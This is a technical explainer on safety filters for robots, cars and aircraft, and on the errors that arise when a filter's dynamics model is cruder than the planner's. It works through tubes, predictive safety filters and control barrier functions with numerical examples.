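# When a safety filter's dynamics model is cruder than the planner's world model

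## Safety filters, planners and the two models they use

A safety filter checks each action before an automated system carries it out, and changes or replaces the action if it would lead to an accident. The planner proposes the actions to achieve some task, and may be a neural network, a program that searches through possible futures, or a person at the controls. The filter's only purpose is to prevent failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists applications of safety filters in road vehicles, two-legged robots, aircraft, spacecraft and manipulator arms.

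Filters and many planners need a dynamics model to make predictions. This is a rule that gives the next state of the system from its present state and the action taken. A dynamics model learned from data, often from camera images, is called a world model. Engineers often give the filter a much simpler model than the planner's, mostly for good reasons. A model gap exists where the simple model's prediction differs from what happens and the planner's model predicts better. There, the filter can pass an action whose harm its model cannot represent, and it can also block a safe action.

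### The loop

Sensors measure the state of the physical system, and the planner computes a desired action from that state. The filter takes the state and the desired action and outputs an actual action, as close to the desired one as safety allows. The actuators carry it out, the system moves, and the cycle repeats, perhaps twenty times a second in a car. The filter doesn't depend on how the planner chose the desired action, so the same filter can work with any planner.

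Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write the dynamics model as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)).

Here x is the state (such as a car's position and speed), u is the action, and d is a disturbance that covers everything the rule leaves out, including wind, motor wear and modelling error. As they point out, some disturbance will always make the equation fit any recorded history. Data can therefore contradict a model only if fitting them requires a disturbance outside the model's limits on d.

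The failure set contains the states that the system must never reach, such as a collision. The safe set contains the states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever, so it excludes some states that are not yet failures. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) work through the exact safe set for a car that approaches a wall at speed v and can brake at a: the distance to the wall must be at least v²/2a. A filter with the wrong value of a therefore has the wrong safe set, even if everything else about it has been carefully proved.

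The last component is a backup policy, which the filter switches to when it refuses an action. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, require that the backup keep the system within a set of resting states once it is there, and that it bring the system into that set from the surrounding states within a fixed time and without an accident. For a car, braking to a standstill usually qualifies. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, suggest that they fly in circles that do not intersect.

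### One decision, step by step

The plainest complete filter is model predictive shielding. One cycle goes like this:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts, with its own dynamics model, the state one control interval later.
3. From that predicted state it simulates the backup policy to the end of a fixed horizon.
4. It checks that the simulated path never enters the failure set and ends among the resting states.
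5. If the check succeeds, the filter passes the planner's action. If not, it replaces the action with the backup.

The filter has to check beyond the next state, because physical systems have inertia and by then it may be too late to act. The replacement in step 5 is always available, since the filter confirmed in the previous cycle that the backup would work from here. By induction, if a working backup exists at the start, one exists at every later step. Mehmood and colleagues prove such a theorem for a filter that stores its last verified sequence of backup commands and uses it whenever a new check fails or takes too long. The theorem holds for any planner output.

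A safety filter's guarantee depends on its dynamics model. Hsu and colleagues note that the basic shielding algorithm assumes this model is fully accurate. Mehmood and colleagues also need an accurate model, but they do not regard the assumption as "overly burdensome" because conventional control theory makes it too. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers conventional control theory, but it is less reassuring if the planner's model is visibly better than the filter's. Some filters allow for a bounded disturbance, but Hess and colleagues stress that the guarantee then covers only the uncertainty that the designers put into the model.

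Some filters adjust the planner's action instead of switching outright. One kind uses a control barrier function, which is non-negative on a safe region and comes with a condition on actions that keeps it non-negative. The filter chooses the action closest to the planner's that meets this condition. Hess and colleagues compare the two styles on a car 8 m from an obstacle, moving at 6 m/s, with maximum braking of 5 m/s² and a planner that never brakes. The switching filter does nothing until 3.6 m remain, then brakes at full force. The barrier filter starts earlier and brakes more gently. Both keep the car safe if the 5 m/s² figure is correct.

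A filter can also reject safe actions when its model is perfect, so a needless rejection is not by itself evidence of a crude model. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the filter's test, which checks only whether the backup would work, not whether the planner's own course is safe. Suppose a planner is about to steer around an obstacle and the backup is to brake in a straight line. If the car is too close to stop, the filter rejects the swerve even though it would have avoided the obstacle. A variant called gatekeeper reduces the problem by simulating more of the planner's course before the switch to the backup. It can then allow the swerve if braking would work once the car has passed the obstacle.

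### Why engineers keep the filter simple

One reason the filter uses a cruder model is that it must finish its computation within every control interval. The computation needed to find the largest possible safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general nonlinear systems at about six variables. Beyond that, designers settle for approximations or a smaller safe set.

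Verification is another reason to use a small model. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a filter is generally easier to verify than a planner because verifying it doesn't require considering the task, and that engineers don't have to repeat the work when the planner changes. But Hess and colleagues say that proving a safe set is safe can take about as much effort as validating the controller it was meant to supervise. If so, there is even more reason to keep the model small.

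Trust is another reason to give the filter a simpler model. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha calls his principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. His example pairs a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify with bubble sort, which is slow but has been proved correct. A small verified guard lets the fast program rearrange the list but not alter its items, checks that the output is in order, and keeps a timer. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

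*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, gives the reasoning behind this as a formula. The probability that a component still works after time t is R = exp(−kCt/E), where C is its logical complexity, E is the effort put into developing it, and k is a constant. Halving the complexity raises reliability as much as doubling the effort. Under the same model, dividing a fixed amount of effort among three independent versions that vote on the answer is nearly always worse than putting it all into a single version. Giving the system a simple core to fall back on works better.

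The Simplex architecture applies this principle to machines. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple, trusted one serves as a backup, and the decision logic rejects any command that might take the system out of the region from which the simple controller can recover. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary one can keep it stable. NVIDIA describes a similar pairing in its DRIVE AV software for cars, with a safety-certified perception and planning stack beside an end-to-end AI stack. This is an example of the architecture but not necessarily of a model gap, because a certified stack doesn't have to use a cruder model.

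A guard can check exactly whether a list is sorted, but to judge whether a steering command is safe, it has to predict what will happen next. Sha recognises that a checker often cannot determine whether a control command is correct, and asks instead whether the resulting state stays within the stability margin. But the guard needs a model to predict that state. Keeping the guard simple makes its code more trustworthy but can make its predictions worse.

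### A robot arm with a one-segment filter

In *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*, Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues (2022) deliberately gave the filter a cruder model. Their simulated arm has one rigid link and two that bend. A bending link has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so they approximated each bending link as a chain of rigid segments connected by springy joints. Using more segments improves the model but slows computation.

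They used ten segments per link, or 46 state variables, as the simulated "truth". The full controller used three segments per link, or 18 variables. It was too slow for real-time use, so they trained a neural network to imitate it and used the network as the planner. The filter used one segment per link, or 10 variables, and a shorter prediction horizon. They reasoned that the filter only has to push unsafe actions back into the safe region and does not have to perform the task well.

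The planner and filter together ran more than eight times faster than the full controller. With the filter, the imitating network violated the constraints (a wall and the ground) much less often. The filter also reduced violations by a second planner, trained by reinforcement learning, but did not eliminate them. Mamedov and colleagues suggest that the filter should be more conservative with this planner. They had already added safety margins to the constraints, by rule of thumb and without a proof.

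The arm was unstable when they based the full controller on the one-segment model. A model too crude to control the arm was therefore still useful in the safety filter, which partly supports their reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining violations came from the missing segments, because the filter also had a shorter horizon and used noisy measurements, and its model always had one segment.

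### Four ways a filter's model can be cruder

The arm shows the effect of missing state variables. A one-segment link can bend at only one place, so the filter's model cannot represent many of the arm's shapes and vibrations, however the stiffness is adjusted.

A model can instead have the right variables but the wrong parameters. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for computing how far a car must stay behind the one in front. The distance depends on both cars' speeds, the rear car's response time, acceleration and minimum braking, and the front car's maximum braking. Most of these values vary. Hot or wet brakes, worn tyres and downhill slopes reduce a car's deceleration, and a bend uses up friction that would otherwise help stop the car. The front car may also have upgraded brakes.

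A filter's model can also lose detail about timing. A filter that predicts in steps can miss a collision between two of them, and Hsu and colleagues warn designers to check for this. Koopman and colleagues found a related error in the original following-distance equation, which compares where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car brakes much better than the front one, a distance can satisfy the equation even though the cars would collide partway through the manoeuvre. Delays also cause errors. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates and enough lead time for sensing and switching among a filter's requirements. At 20 m/s, a car travels 2 m during each tenth of a second of actuator lag that the model omits. Engineers call such omitted behaviour unmodeled dynamics.

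Finally, the filter's perception may miss a distinction that matters. If its inputs do not separate wet road from dry, it must use one friction value for both, even if its equations are flawless. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and answers in words. The model labels the road as dry, wet or snow-covered every two seconds, and the label sets the friction in the car's safety limits. This improves on a single friction value, but bare ice has no label of its own. Filters that read the state from a planner's learned world model can also miss distinctions, and those omissions are harder to see, as later experiments show.

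### False acceptance and false refusal

The filter on a single car can make both false acceptances, where it passes an action that leads to failure, and false refusals, where it blocks a safe action.

The car is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road, 60 m from a broken-down lorry. The planner's model accounts for the wet road and gives braking of 4 m/s², so the car needs 50 m to stop. The filter's model has braking of 8 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. The planner proposes to hold speed for one more second, which would leave 40 m. The filter passes the action because 40 m is more than the 25 m it predicts the car needs. A second later, the planner proposes the same action again. This would leave only 20 m, so the filter rejects it and brakes. The car needs 50 m but has only 40 m, and it hits the lorry at about 9 m/s. If the filter had rejected the first proposal and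 braked, the car would have stopped with 10 m to spare.

The numbers are plausible. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, the official British guidance, gives stopping distances in the wet as at least double those on dry roads. Part of the appeal of filters is that the planner can leave safety to them. Hsu and colleagues show that this division of labour involves no loss when the filter is perfect, though their result has limits, discussed later. A planner designed this way may hold its speed simply because doing so saves a second, even though it has the better model.

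The error can also go the other way. Suppose the road is dry and the brakes deliver 8 m/s², but the filter's model uses the wet-road value of 4 m/s². The model predicts a stopping distance of 50 m, and only 40 m would remain after the proposed second, so the filter rejects the action and brakes. Nobody is hurt, but the braking is unnecessary because the car could have stopped in 25 m, with 15 m to spare.

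A filter's conservatism is the amount of safe behaviour it rejects in order to stay safe, and it can make a system less useful. Mehmood and colleagues remark that a filter that rejects everything is trivially safe. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Koopman and colleagues conclude that few people would want to use a car that kept the following distance for an icy hill everywhere it drove.

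With a single fixed braking value, the designer can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Choosing 4 m/s² prevents the collision in the wet but causes unnecessary braking in the dry. To reduce both errors, the filter needs more information. Yang and colleagues' car, whose limits varied with the road and the visibility, completed all its trials in a driving simulator and did better than a conventional controller. Its safety then depends on the road being labelled correctly, because labelling a wet road "dry" would bring back the first collision. The alternative is to keep the crude model and prove a bound on its error, which is the idea behind tubes.

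## Theory: predictive filters that bound model error with tubes

A crude model is safe to use if its errors have a known limit. Suppose a filter's prediction of a car's position is never wrong by more than a metre. If the filter keeps the predicted position more than a metre from every obstacle, the real car won't hit any of them. In control engineering, a tube is a region around the predicted path that must contain the true path as long as the model error stays within an assumed bound. Constraint tightening means shrinking the permitted region by the size of the tube, which in this example is the one-metre margin around each obstacle.

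Both ideas come from robust model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again from the new state. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) used them in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* to build a safety filter for planners that learn by trial and error.

### Searching for a backup plan

Model predictive shielding simulates one fixed backup policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter searches for a backup plan instead, so it can find ways out that a fixed policy would miss. At each step it chooses N actions u(0), …, u(N−1) that

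minimise ‖p − u(0)‖

subject to these conditions:

- x(0) is the measured state;
- x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)) at every step of the plan;
- every x(i) lies in the permitted set X, and every u(i) in the set U of actions that the actuators can deliver;
- x(N) lies in the terminal safe set S.

Here p is the planner's proposed action and f is the filter's dynamics model. The filter applies only u(0), then solves the problem again at the next step. If a safe plan can begin with the planner's action, the minimum is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the closest action that can begin a safe plan. It might change the steering slightly where a shielding filter would brake.

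Without the last condition, the filter would accept a plan that ended at full speed just short of a wall. The terminal safe set contains states from which a known controller keeps the system within its limits forever, such as those near a resting state. The controller may let the state leave S, as long as it stays in X.

Because of that freedom, a full-length plan can exist at one step and not at the next. The filter then solves the problem again with a horizon of N−1. A solution exists because the N−1 remaining actions of the last successful plan still lead to S. The horizon keeps shrinking until a full-length plan becomes available or the system reaches S, where the terminal controller takes over. With a perfect model, one working plan at the start is therefore enough to keep the system safe indefinitely.

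### A tube in one dimension

Model error breaks this argument, because the system no longer arrives where the plan put it. A one-dimensional example shows how much room the filter then has to leave. A cart on a rail moves by roughly the distance commanded:

x⁺ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

Here x is the cart's position, x⁺ its next position, u the command and w the error. The rail ends at x = 1. The filter's model leaves out w, so it predicts z⁺ = z + v, where z is the planned position and v the planned command. The deviation is e = x − z.

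If the cart carries out the planned commands unchanged, u = v, and subtracting one equation from the other gives e⁺ = e + w. The deviation can grow by 0.1 at every step and reach 1.0 after ten. A ten-step plan would have to end at or below zero to guarantee that the cart stays on the rail.

Now let the cart measure its position and correct half the deviation at each step, so that u = v − 0.5e. Then

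e⁺ = (x + v − 0.5e + w) − (z + v) = 0.5e + w.

At each step, half of the old deviation remains and the new error adds at most 0.1. A deviation that starts at zero therefore never exceeds the value that solves r = 0.5r + 0.1, which is r = 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The filter keeps planned positions at or below 0.8 so that the real cart stays at or below 1.

| Steps ahead | Tube radius without feedback | Tube radius with feedback |
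| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.200 |

Feedback uses some of the actuators' range. A deviation of 0.2 needs a correction of 0.1, so if the cart can move at most 2 per step, the plan can use only 1.9. This matters most in an emergency stop. If the backup plan is braking as hard as possible, the car has no spare braking to make up a shortfall, and the tube grows as if there were no feedback. The filter must either plan gentler stops or assume the weakest braking the car might have.

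### The filter with an uncertain model

Wabersich and Zeilinger extend this construction to nonlinear systems. They scale each limit so that it has the form "some quantity is at most 1", and replace the 1 by 1 − ε(i) at step i of the plan, where

ε(i) = ε(1 − qⁱ)/(1 − q).

Here ε is the allowance for one step's error, and q, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a deviation that remains after each step under good feedback. For the cart, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.5, and the formula gives the right-hand column of the table. The filter tightens the action limits and the terminal set in the same way.

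The proof requires a feedback law with this property to exist near every planned path, but the designer doesn't have to write it down, because replanning from the measured state at every step provides the correction.

A single error bound for all states and actions may be very large, because a learned model can be accurate where it has data and poor elsewhere. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore add a condition to the optimisation problem based on a confidence map, which assigns to each state and action a set that should contain the model's error there. The designer picks an admissible error set, and the filter accepts a plan only if the confidence set at every step fits inside it. This keeps plans out of regions where the model is poor without computing those regions in advance. The admissible set also shrinks along the plan, so that a feasible plan still exists when the filter replans.

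Their main theorem is that for every tightening ε there is some error size ê above zero with the following property. If the admissible set contains no error larger than ê, and the problem has a solution at the start, then the system stays within its limits at all future times with probability at least p_S, a level that the designer chooses. The planner can propose anything. The theorem assumes:

- a terminal safe set with a controller that works on the real system;
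- feedback that can pull the system back towards its plan;
- a confidence map that changes smoothly and is valid, meaning that with probability p_S it contains the true error at every time, for every state and every action.

The theorem shows that a small enough error exists, but not that a particular robot's model has achieved it. The proof builds ê from constants that may be hard to obtain, so Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest a simpler procedure. The designer simulates the system many times, with random starting states and model parameters, and reduces ê until no run breaks the tightened limits. Because the random parameters come from the learned model's own probability distribution, this procedure tests the tube only against uncertainty that the model already includes. It cannot reveal kinds of error that the model leaves out.

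Their example has this weakness. A simulated pendulum had to learn to swing from hanging to upright without passing 185°, which left only 5° for overshoot. The terminal safe set was the region within 30° of hanging straight down, at no more than 30° per second, with the motor off. The pendulum was upright after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds, and never broke a limit. The same learning method did break limits without the filter. The filter also intervened less as the model improved.

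However, the learned model was a degree-five polynomial, which can't exactly match the sine in a pendulum's equation of motion. The confidence map came from the regression's standard deviation, which measures uncertainty about the polynomial's coefficients assuming that some set of coefficients is right. The filter worked, but the example doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions.

### Choosing and computing the tube

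Correcting half the cart's deviation was an arbitrary choice. Correcting all of it would give a tube radius of 0.1, and the corrections would still need only 0.1 of the actuators' range. No feedback can make the tube smaller, because feedback can act only after the error has occurred. In a system with several state variables, the best feedback is less obvious and can depend on which limit is closest.

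Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* that earlier predictive filters can be overly cautious because they fix the feedback in advance. Their filter chooses the feedback and the backup path together at every step. It solves for matrices that describe how each disturbance affects every later state and action, rather than searching over feedback gains directly. For a linear system these matrices obey linear equations, so the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

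Leeman and colleagues compared their filter with an earlier one on a simulated object with a position and a velocity. Their filter's safe set was nearly as large as the largest one possible and much larger than the earlier filter's, and its strongest interventions were milder. It took 65.7 milliseconds per decision, against 4.8 for the earlier filter. They also built a version that computes a simple box-shaped safe set in advance and takes 0.031 milliseconds per decision, but it may intervene more often and more strongly. Choosing a crude dynamics model involves a similar trade-off between speed and how much the filter intervenes.

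Imperfect sensors also widen the tube. Suppose the cart's position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05. The feedback then corrects half of the measured deviation, which includes this error, so the radius becomes (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05)/0.5 = 0.25. The filter must keep planned positions below 0.75.

*Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) treats the general case with two tubes, one bounding the distance between the true state and its estimate and the other bounding the distance between the estimate and the plan. The theorem requires a known bound on the disturbance and a valid bound on the error of the first estimate. The filter was tested on a simulated mass on a spring, with a sensor that measured its position but not its speed. The mass started at 0.79, moving towards a limit of 0.85. The unfiltered commands took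 it over the limit immediately, while the filtered ones kept it within the limit for all 60 steps. The run began with a perfect estimate, so it didn't test what happens if the bound on the first estimate's error is wrong.

Tubes can also protect filters that use a control barrier function and a fixed backup policy. Van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, simulate the backup with the simple model and put a growing ball around each predicted state. The ball must stay in the safe region throughout and end inside a set where the backup can hold the system despite disturbances. Their general formula for its radius after time τ is

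(ξ/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1),

where ξ is the bound on the disturbance and L limits how fast the backup dynamics can drive neighbouring states apart.

This formula holds for a wide class of systems, but it can be very loose. In one of the paper's examples, an object brakes at full force, with ξ = 0.08 and, from its equations, L = 1. The radius is 0.05 after half a second and 0.20 after 1.25 seconds. After five seconds it would be 11.8, although a disturbance of at most 0.08 could displace the state by no more than about 1.5. A longer horizon therefore enlarges the safe set at first, because the backup has more time to work, but later shrinks it as the radius grows.

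If the backup draws neighbouring paths together at rate k, the ball's radius is (ξ/k)(1 − e^(−kτ)) and never exceeds ξ/k, just as the cart's tube never exceeds 0.1/0.5. Van Wijk and colleagues used this tighter formula for a simulated spacecraft that must not spin faster than 1 radian per second. With disturbances of up to 0.1 radians per second squared, the spacecraft exceeded the limit several times under the standard filter but never under theirs. The extra computation is negligible, since the radii are known in advance.

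All these filters allow for the worst disturbance at every moment, even when the actual one is steady and easy to measure. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter that estimates the disturbance while the system runs and adds a margin for the error in that estimate. A constant side wind would then need a smaller margin, because the filter can include most of the wind's effect in its prediction. The guarantee depends on a bound on the estimator's error.

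### What the tube costs

The cart's tube radius is twice the error bound. Planned positions can go up to 0.8 with a bound of 0.1, up to 0.4 with a bound of 0.3, and only up to 0 with a bound of 0.5. The filter always applies these limits, even if the real error is usually tiny.

The pendulum's margins were wide too. Wabersich and Zeilinger set ε to 0.02 and q to about 0.995, so feedback removed only half a per cent of a deviation at each step. Their formula tightened the limits by 38 per cent by the end of a twenty-step plan, so every full-length plan had to end within about 19° of hanging straight down instead of 30°. With a much longer horizon, the tightening would exceed 100 per cent and no plan would qualify.

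A tube doesn't stop the car from braking needlessly on dry roads either. When the car is already braking fully, feedback has no extra braking force to make corrections with, so the filter has to reserve the wet-road stopping distance of 50 m even when the road is dry.

### Whether the bound covers the planner's actions

Designers who want fewer refusals can assume a smaller error bound, but the guarantee fails if the true error can exceed that bound. Suppose the filter still assumes errors of at most 0.1 for the cart, but the true error can reach 0.3. The real tube then has a radius of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A plan that stays at the tightened limit of 0.8 can lead to a true position of 1.4, which is 0.4 past the end of the rail, even though every calculation in the filter is correct.

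A careful engineer could arrive at this bound from operating data. Suppose the cart moves 20 per cent further than commanded, so the model's error is 0.2u. Operators run it for months with commands of up to 0.5, and no recorded error exceeds 0.1. More months of the same data would only make the bound look more reliable. Then a new planner commands a move of 1.5 from −0.7. The filter predicts a position of 0.8 and passes the command, but the cart goes to 1.1.

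This is why the confidence map in Wabersich and Zeilinger's theorem has to be valid for every state and action, including unusual ones. Their condition on plans is a sensible defence, because the filter will reject the 1.5 move if the map assigns large errors to commands far outside the data. Some regression methods do widen their error estimates for such commands, but by how much depends on assumptions about how smoothly the real system behaves.

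A uniform map offers no such protection. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow a uniform map for models such as deep networks if plentiful data cover the whole state and action space, but data from ordinary operation rarely do. Conformal prediction, which sets error limits from a model's past errors, has the same problem when the planner's behaviour changes. A map from states and actions to errors also fails if the error depends on something the model's state leaves out, such as actuator lag.

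A fixed backup policy reduces the amount of testing needed. A shielding filter follows the same backup policy after the first control interval, so engineers can test that policy repeatedly. They still have to test it from unusual states, because the planner determines where the backup starts. The predictive safety filter is more flexible because its backup plans can use any permitted actions, but it lacks this testing advantage for the same reason.

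A hardware experiment shows that even a rough allowance for model error can help. In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) flew a small quadcopter with a filter that modelled it as a point with directly controlled acceleration. They treated the difference between this model and the real aircraft as a bounded disturbance. In each cycle, the filter simulated its backup policy under 64 random disturbance sequences, many of them at the extremes of the permitted range, and used the worst result.

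On six random flight paths with an obstacle placed where the path was densest, the filter without this allowance collided every time, while the robust filter never did. The comparison depends partly on tuning, because a more cautious setting also kept the simpler filter clear of the obstacle. The robust filter was safe at every setting that Knoedler and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that it protects only against the disturbances it samples, so its safety isn't fully guaranteed. Six random paths are also little evidence of how it would perform with a planner that seeks out extreme manoeuvres.

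### Recovering after a violation

When an error exceeds its bound, the predictive filter may have no valid plan. A cart at 1.2 already violates the limit, so no plan from there can satisfy every condition, and the optimisation returns no action when one is most urgently needed. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that even minor errors in the design assumptions can leave the filter without a valid plan.

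To fix this, they let plans break the state limits but penalize the violations. At each step, the filter first computes the smallest total violation that any plan can achieve, with a heavy weight on missing the terminal set. Then, among plans that stay within those violations, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the planner's action. If a plan without violations exists under the tightened limits, the filter returns to normal operation.

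Relaxing the limits alone would always produce an action, but might not bring the system back. The predicted violation could stay the same size and remain a few steps ahead each time the filter replans. Wabersich and Zeilinger prevent this by making the limits slightly stricter at each later step of the plan. When a predicted violation moves one step closer, the limit at that step is looser, so the violation becomes smaller. They also require a control barrier function around the terminal set, so that plans that cannot yet reach the set get closer to it over time.

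They prove that the smallest weighted violation is itself a control barrier function. It falls over time, and the system returns towards the states from which a plan without violations exists. The proof covers only starting points where the weighted violation is below a threshold, and it assumes the model is accurate during the recovery. Recovery is also more useful for some limits than others. A motor that has exceeded its temperature limit can cool down, and a car that has entered its safety margin can back out, but a collision cannot be undone.

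### Disturbances with no fixed bound

Some disturbances are rare, short and violent. A fixed bound on a disturbance's size has to cover the worst moment, so the filter assumes that the disturbance could stay that strong indefinitely. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) instead limits the disturbance's total effort, for example its size added up over time. For each state, J is the least effort that would cause a failure under the backup policy. The filter has a budget D, and it passes the planner's actions while J is above D and switches to the backup when J falls to D or below.

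If the system fails, J must have fallen from D to zero after last crossing D, with the backup in control throughout. By the definition of J, that fall requires a disturbance effort of at least D. A disturbance with less total effort therefore cannot cause a failure, however strong its peak. Only effort after the last crossing counts, so the limit in effect resets whenever J climbs back above D.

On a dry road, the car brakes at 8 m/s² and needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. Suppose something shoves it forward at 20 m/s² for a tenth of a second, which adds 2 m/s to its speed. A filter with a budget of slightly more than 2 m/s reserves enough distance to stop from 22 m/s, or about 30 m. A filter with a fixed bound of 20 m/s² would find no safe distance for a moving car, because it has to allow for a shove that never ends, and one that strong would overpower the brakes.

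An effort budget suits gusts and sudden swerves by others better than it suits a steady model error, such as a braking figure that is wrong throughout the stop. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the missing 4 m/s² acts as a disturbance for all five seconds of the stop, a total effort of 20 m/s. A budget that large would also have to cover a sudden gain of 20 m/s at the start, so the filter would reserve the stopping distance from 40 m/s. That distance is 100 m, twice what a fixed bound on the braking requires.

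So and colleagues mostly tested the kind of disturbances that favour their method. In one simulation, a robot had to cross a crowd of five faster agents that sometimes lurched towards it. Filters with small fixed bounds were not safe enough and those with large bounds made too little progress, while LEAP-CBF balanced safety and progress better than any of them. It also did best when six simulated robots with delayed actuators swapped places, although it had not been trained with delays. On hardware, a four-legged robot walked between waypoints while a small drone randomly turned towards it, and LEAP-CBF again did better than the other filters.

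The guarantee holds for the exact value of J, which is hard to compute for systems like these. To approximate it, So and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a neural network against an adversary that searches for the smallest disturbance that causes a failure. If the adversary misses a small one, the network overestimates J and the filter can pass an action it should have blocked. The researchers state that the guarantees don't automatically extend to the learned version. J also depends on where the designers let disturbances enter the model. In their simulations, disturbances acted through the controls of the robot and of the agents around it, so the budget did not cover errors that enter elsewhere.

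## Theory: filters built on reduced-order models

A tube treats everything the filter's model omits as a disturbance of limited size. This works better for wind than for a missing state variable. If the model omits the brakes' response time, its error depends on the commands of the last second or so, and the planner changes that error whenever it changes its commands.

Control engineers have studied this problem mainly in filters that combine a control barrier function with a reduced-order model, which keeps only some of the system's state variables. They use the reduced-order model because constructing a control barrier function for a robot with many state variables remains an open challenge, as Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024) explain in *Safety-Critical Control for Autonomous Systems*. It is easy to construct one for a simple model that treats the robot as a point moving at whatever velocity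 it is given.

### The smallest change that satisfies the condition

Suppose a system obeys x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, u the action and the prime means rate of change. A function h that is non-negative on the region to be protected is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available action achieves

h′ ≥ −αh.

The constant α is positive. The condition allows h to fall quickly where h is large, only slowly near the edge of the region, and not at all at the edge, where h = 0. It implies that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

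The filter takes the planner's proposed action p and chooses the u that

minimises ‖u − p‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

The action appears only linearly in the condition, so a computer can solve the problem very quickly, and the filter doesn't simulate the future. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a larger protected region can make such a filter less conservative, but that the frequency of interventions also depends on how the designer sets up the function and the filter.

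Suppose a cart is at distance x from a wall. In the filter's model, the cart's velocity always equals the command v, so x′ = v, with negative values meaning motion towards the wall. With h = x, the condition becomes v ≥ −αx. If α is 1 per second, the cart may approach at up to 10 m/s from 10 m away and at up to 1 m/s from 1 m away. The filter reduces any faster command to this limit, so in its model the cart never reaches the wall.

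Distance works as a barrier function here only because the command sets the velocity directly. Cohen, Molnar and Ames point out that distance no longer qualifies if the command sets a force, because h can be positive when the cart is already moving too fast to stop. In a model without velocity, such states are indistinguishable from safe ones.

### A cart that responds late

Let the real cart's velocity follow the command at a rate λ:

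x″ = −λ(x′ − v).

After a sudden change of command, the cart makes up about 63 per cent of the difference in 1/λ seconds. If the planner always pushes to the limit, the filter outputs v = −αx, and the motion obeys

x″ + λx′ + λαx = 0.

This is the equation of a damped spring. The solution oscillates, and so passes through the wall at x = 0, when λ is less than 4α.

With α = 1 and λ = 4, a cart that starts at rest at distance x₀ follows x = x₀(1 + 2t)e^(−2t) and never crosses the wall. With λ = 2, it follows x = x₀e^(−t)(cos t + sin t), crosses the wall after 2.4 seconds and overshoots by up to e^(−π)x₀, or 4.3 per cent of the starting distance. If the cart instead starts at the full permitted speed, it follows x = x₀e^(−t)cos t and overshoots by up to 6.7 per cent.

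| Response rate λ (with α = 1) | Overshoot, starting at rest | Overshoot, starting at full permitted speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 16% | 30% |

The filter's command satisfies v ≥ −αx at every moment of these runs, so its check never fails. The filter causes the oscillation by making the command depend on position, which closes a feedback loop around the lag. The lag alone doesn't cause it, since the velocity settles without overshooting when the command is constant. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) describes a related problem in simulated flight control. A barrier filter kept the aircraft's pitch rate within bounds, but while active it changed the dynamics of the whole control loop, so the flight controller's guaranteed robustness margins no longer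 applied.

How far the cart crosses the wall depends on how the planner approaches it. With the same filter and cart (α = 1, λ = 2), the cart doesn't cross if the planner starts at rest and never commands more than half the permitted speed. It crosses by 0.43 m if the planner stops 10 m away and then commands the full permitted speed, and by 0.67 m if the planner cruises at 10 m/s until the filter intervenes at 10 m. If the planner first backs up to 20 m, stops, and then commands the full permitted speed, the cart crosses by 0.86 m. Tests using only the half-speed planner would not reveal any problem with the filter.

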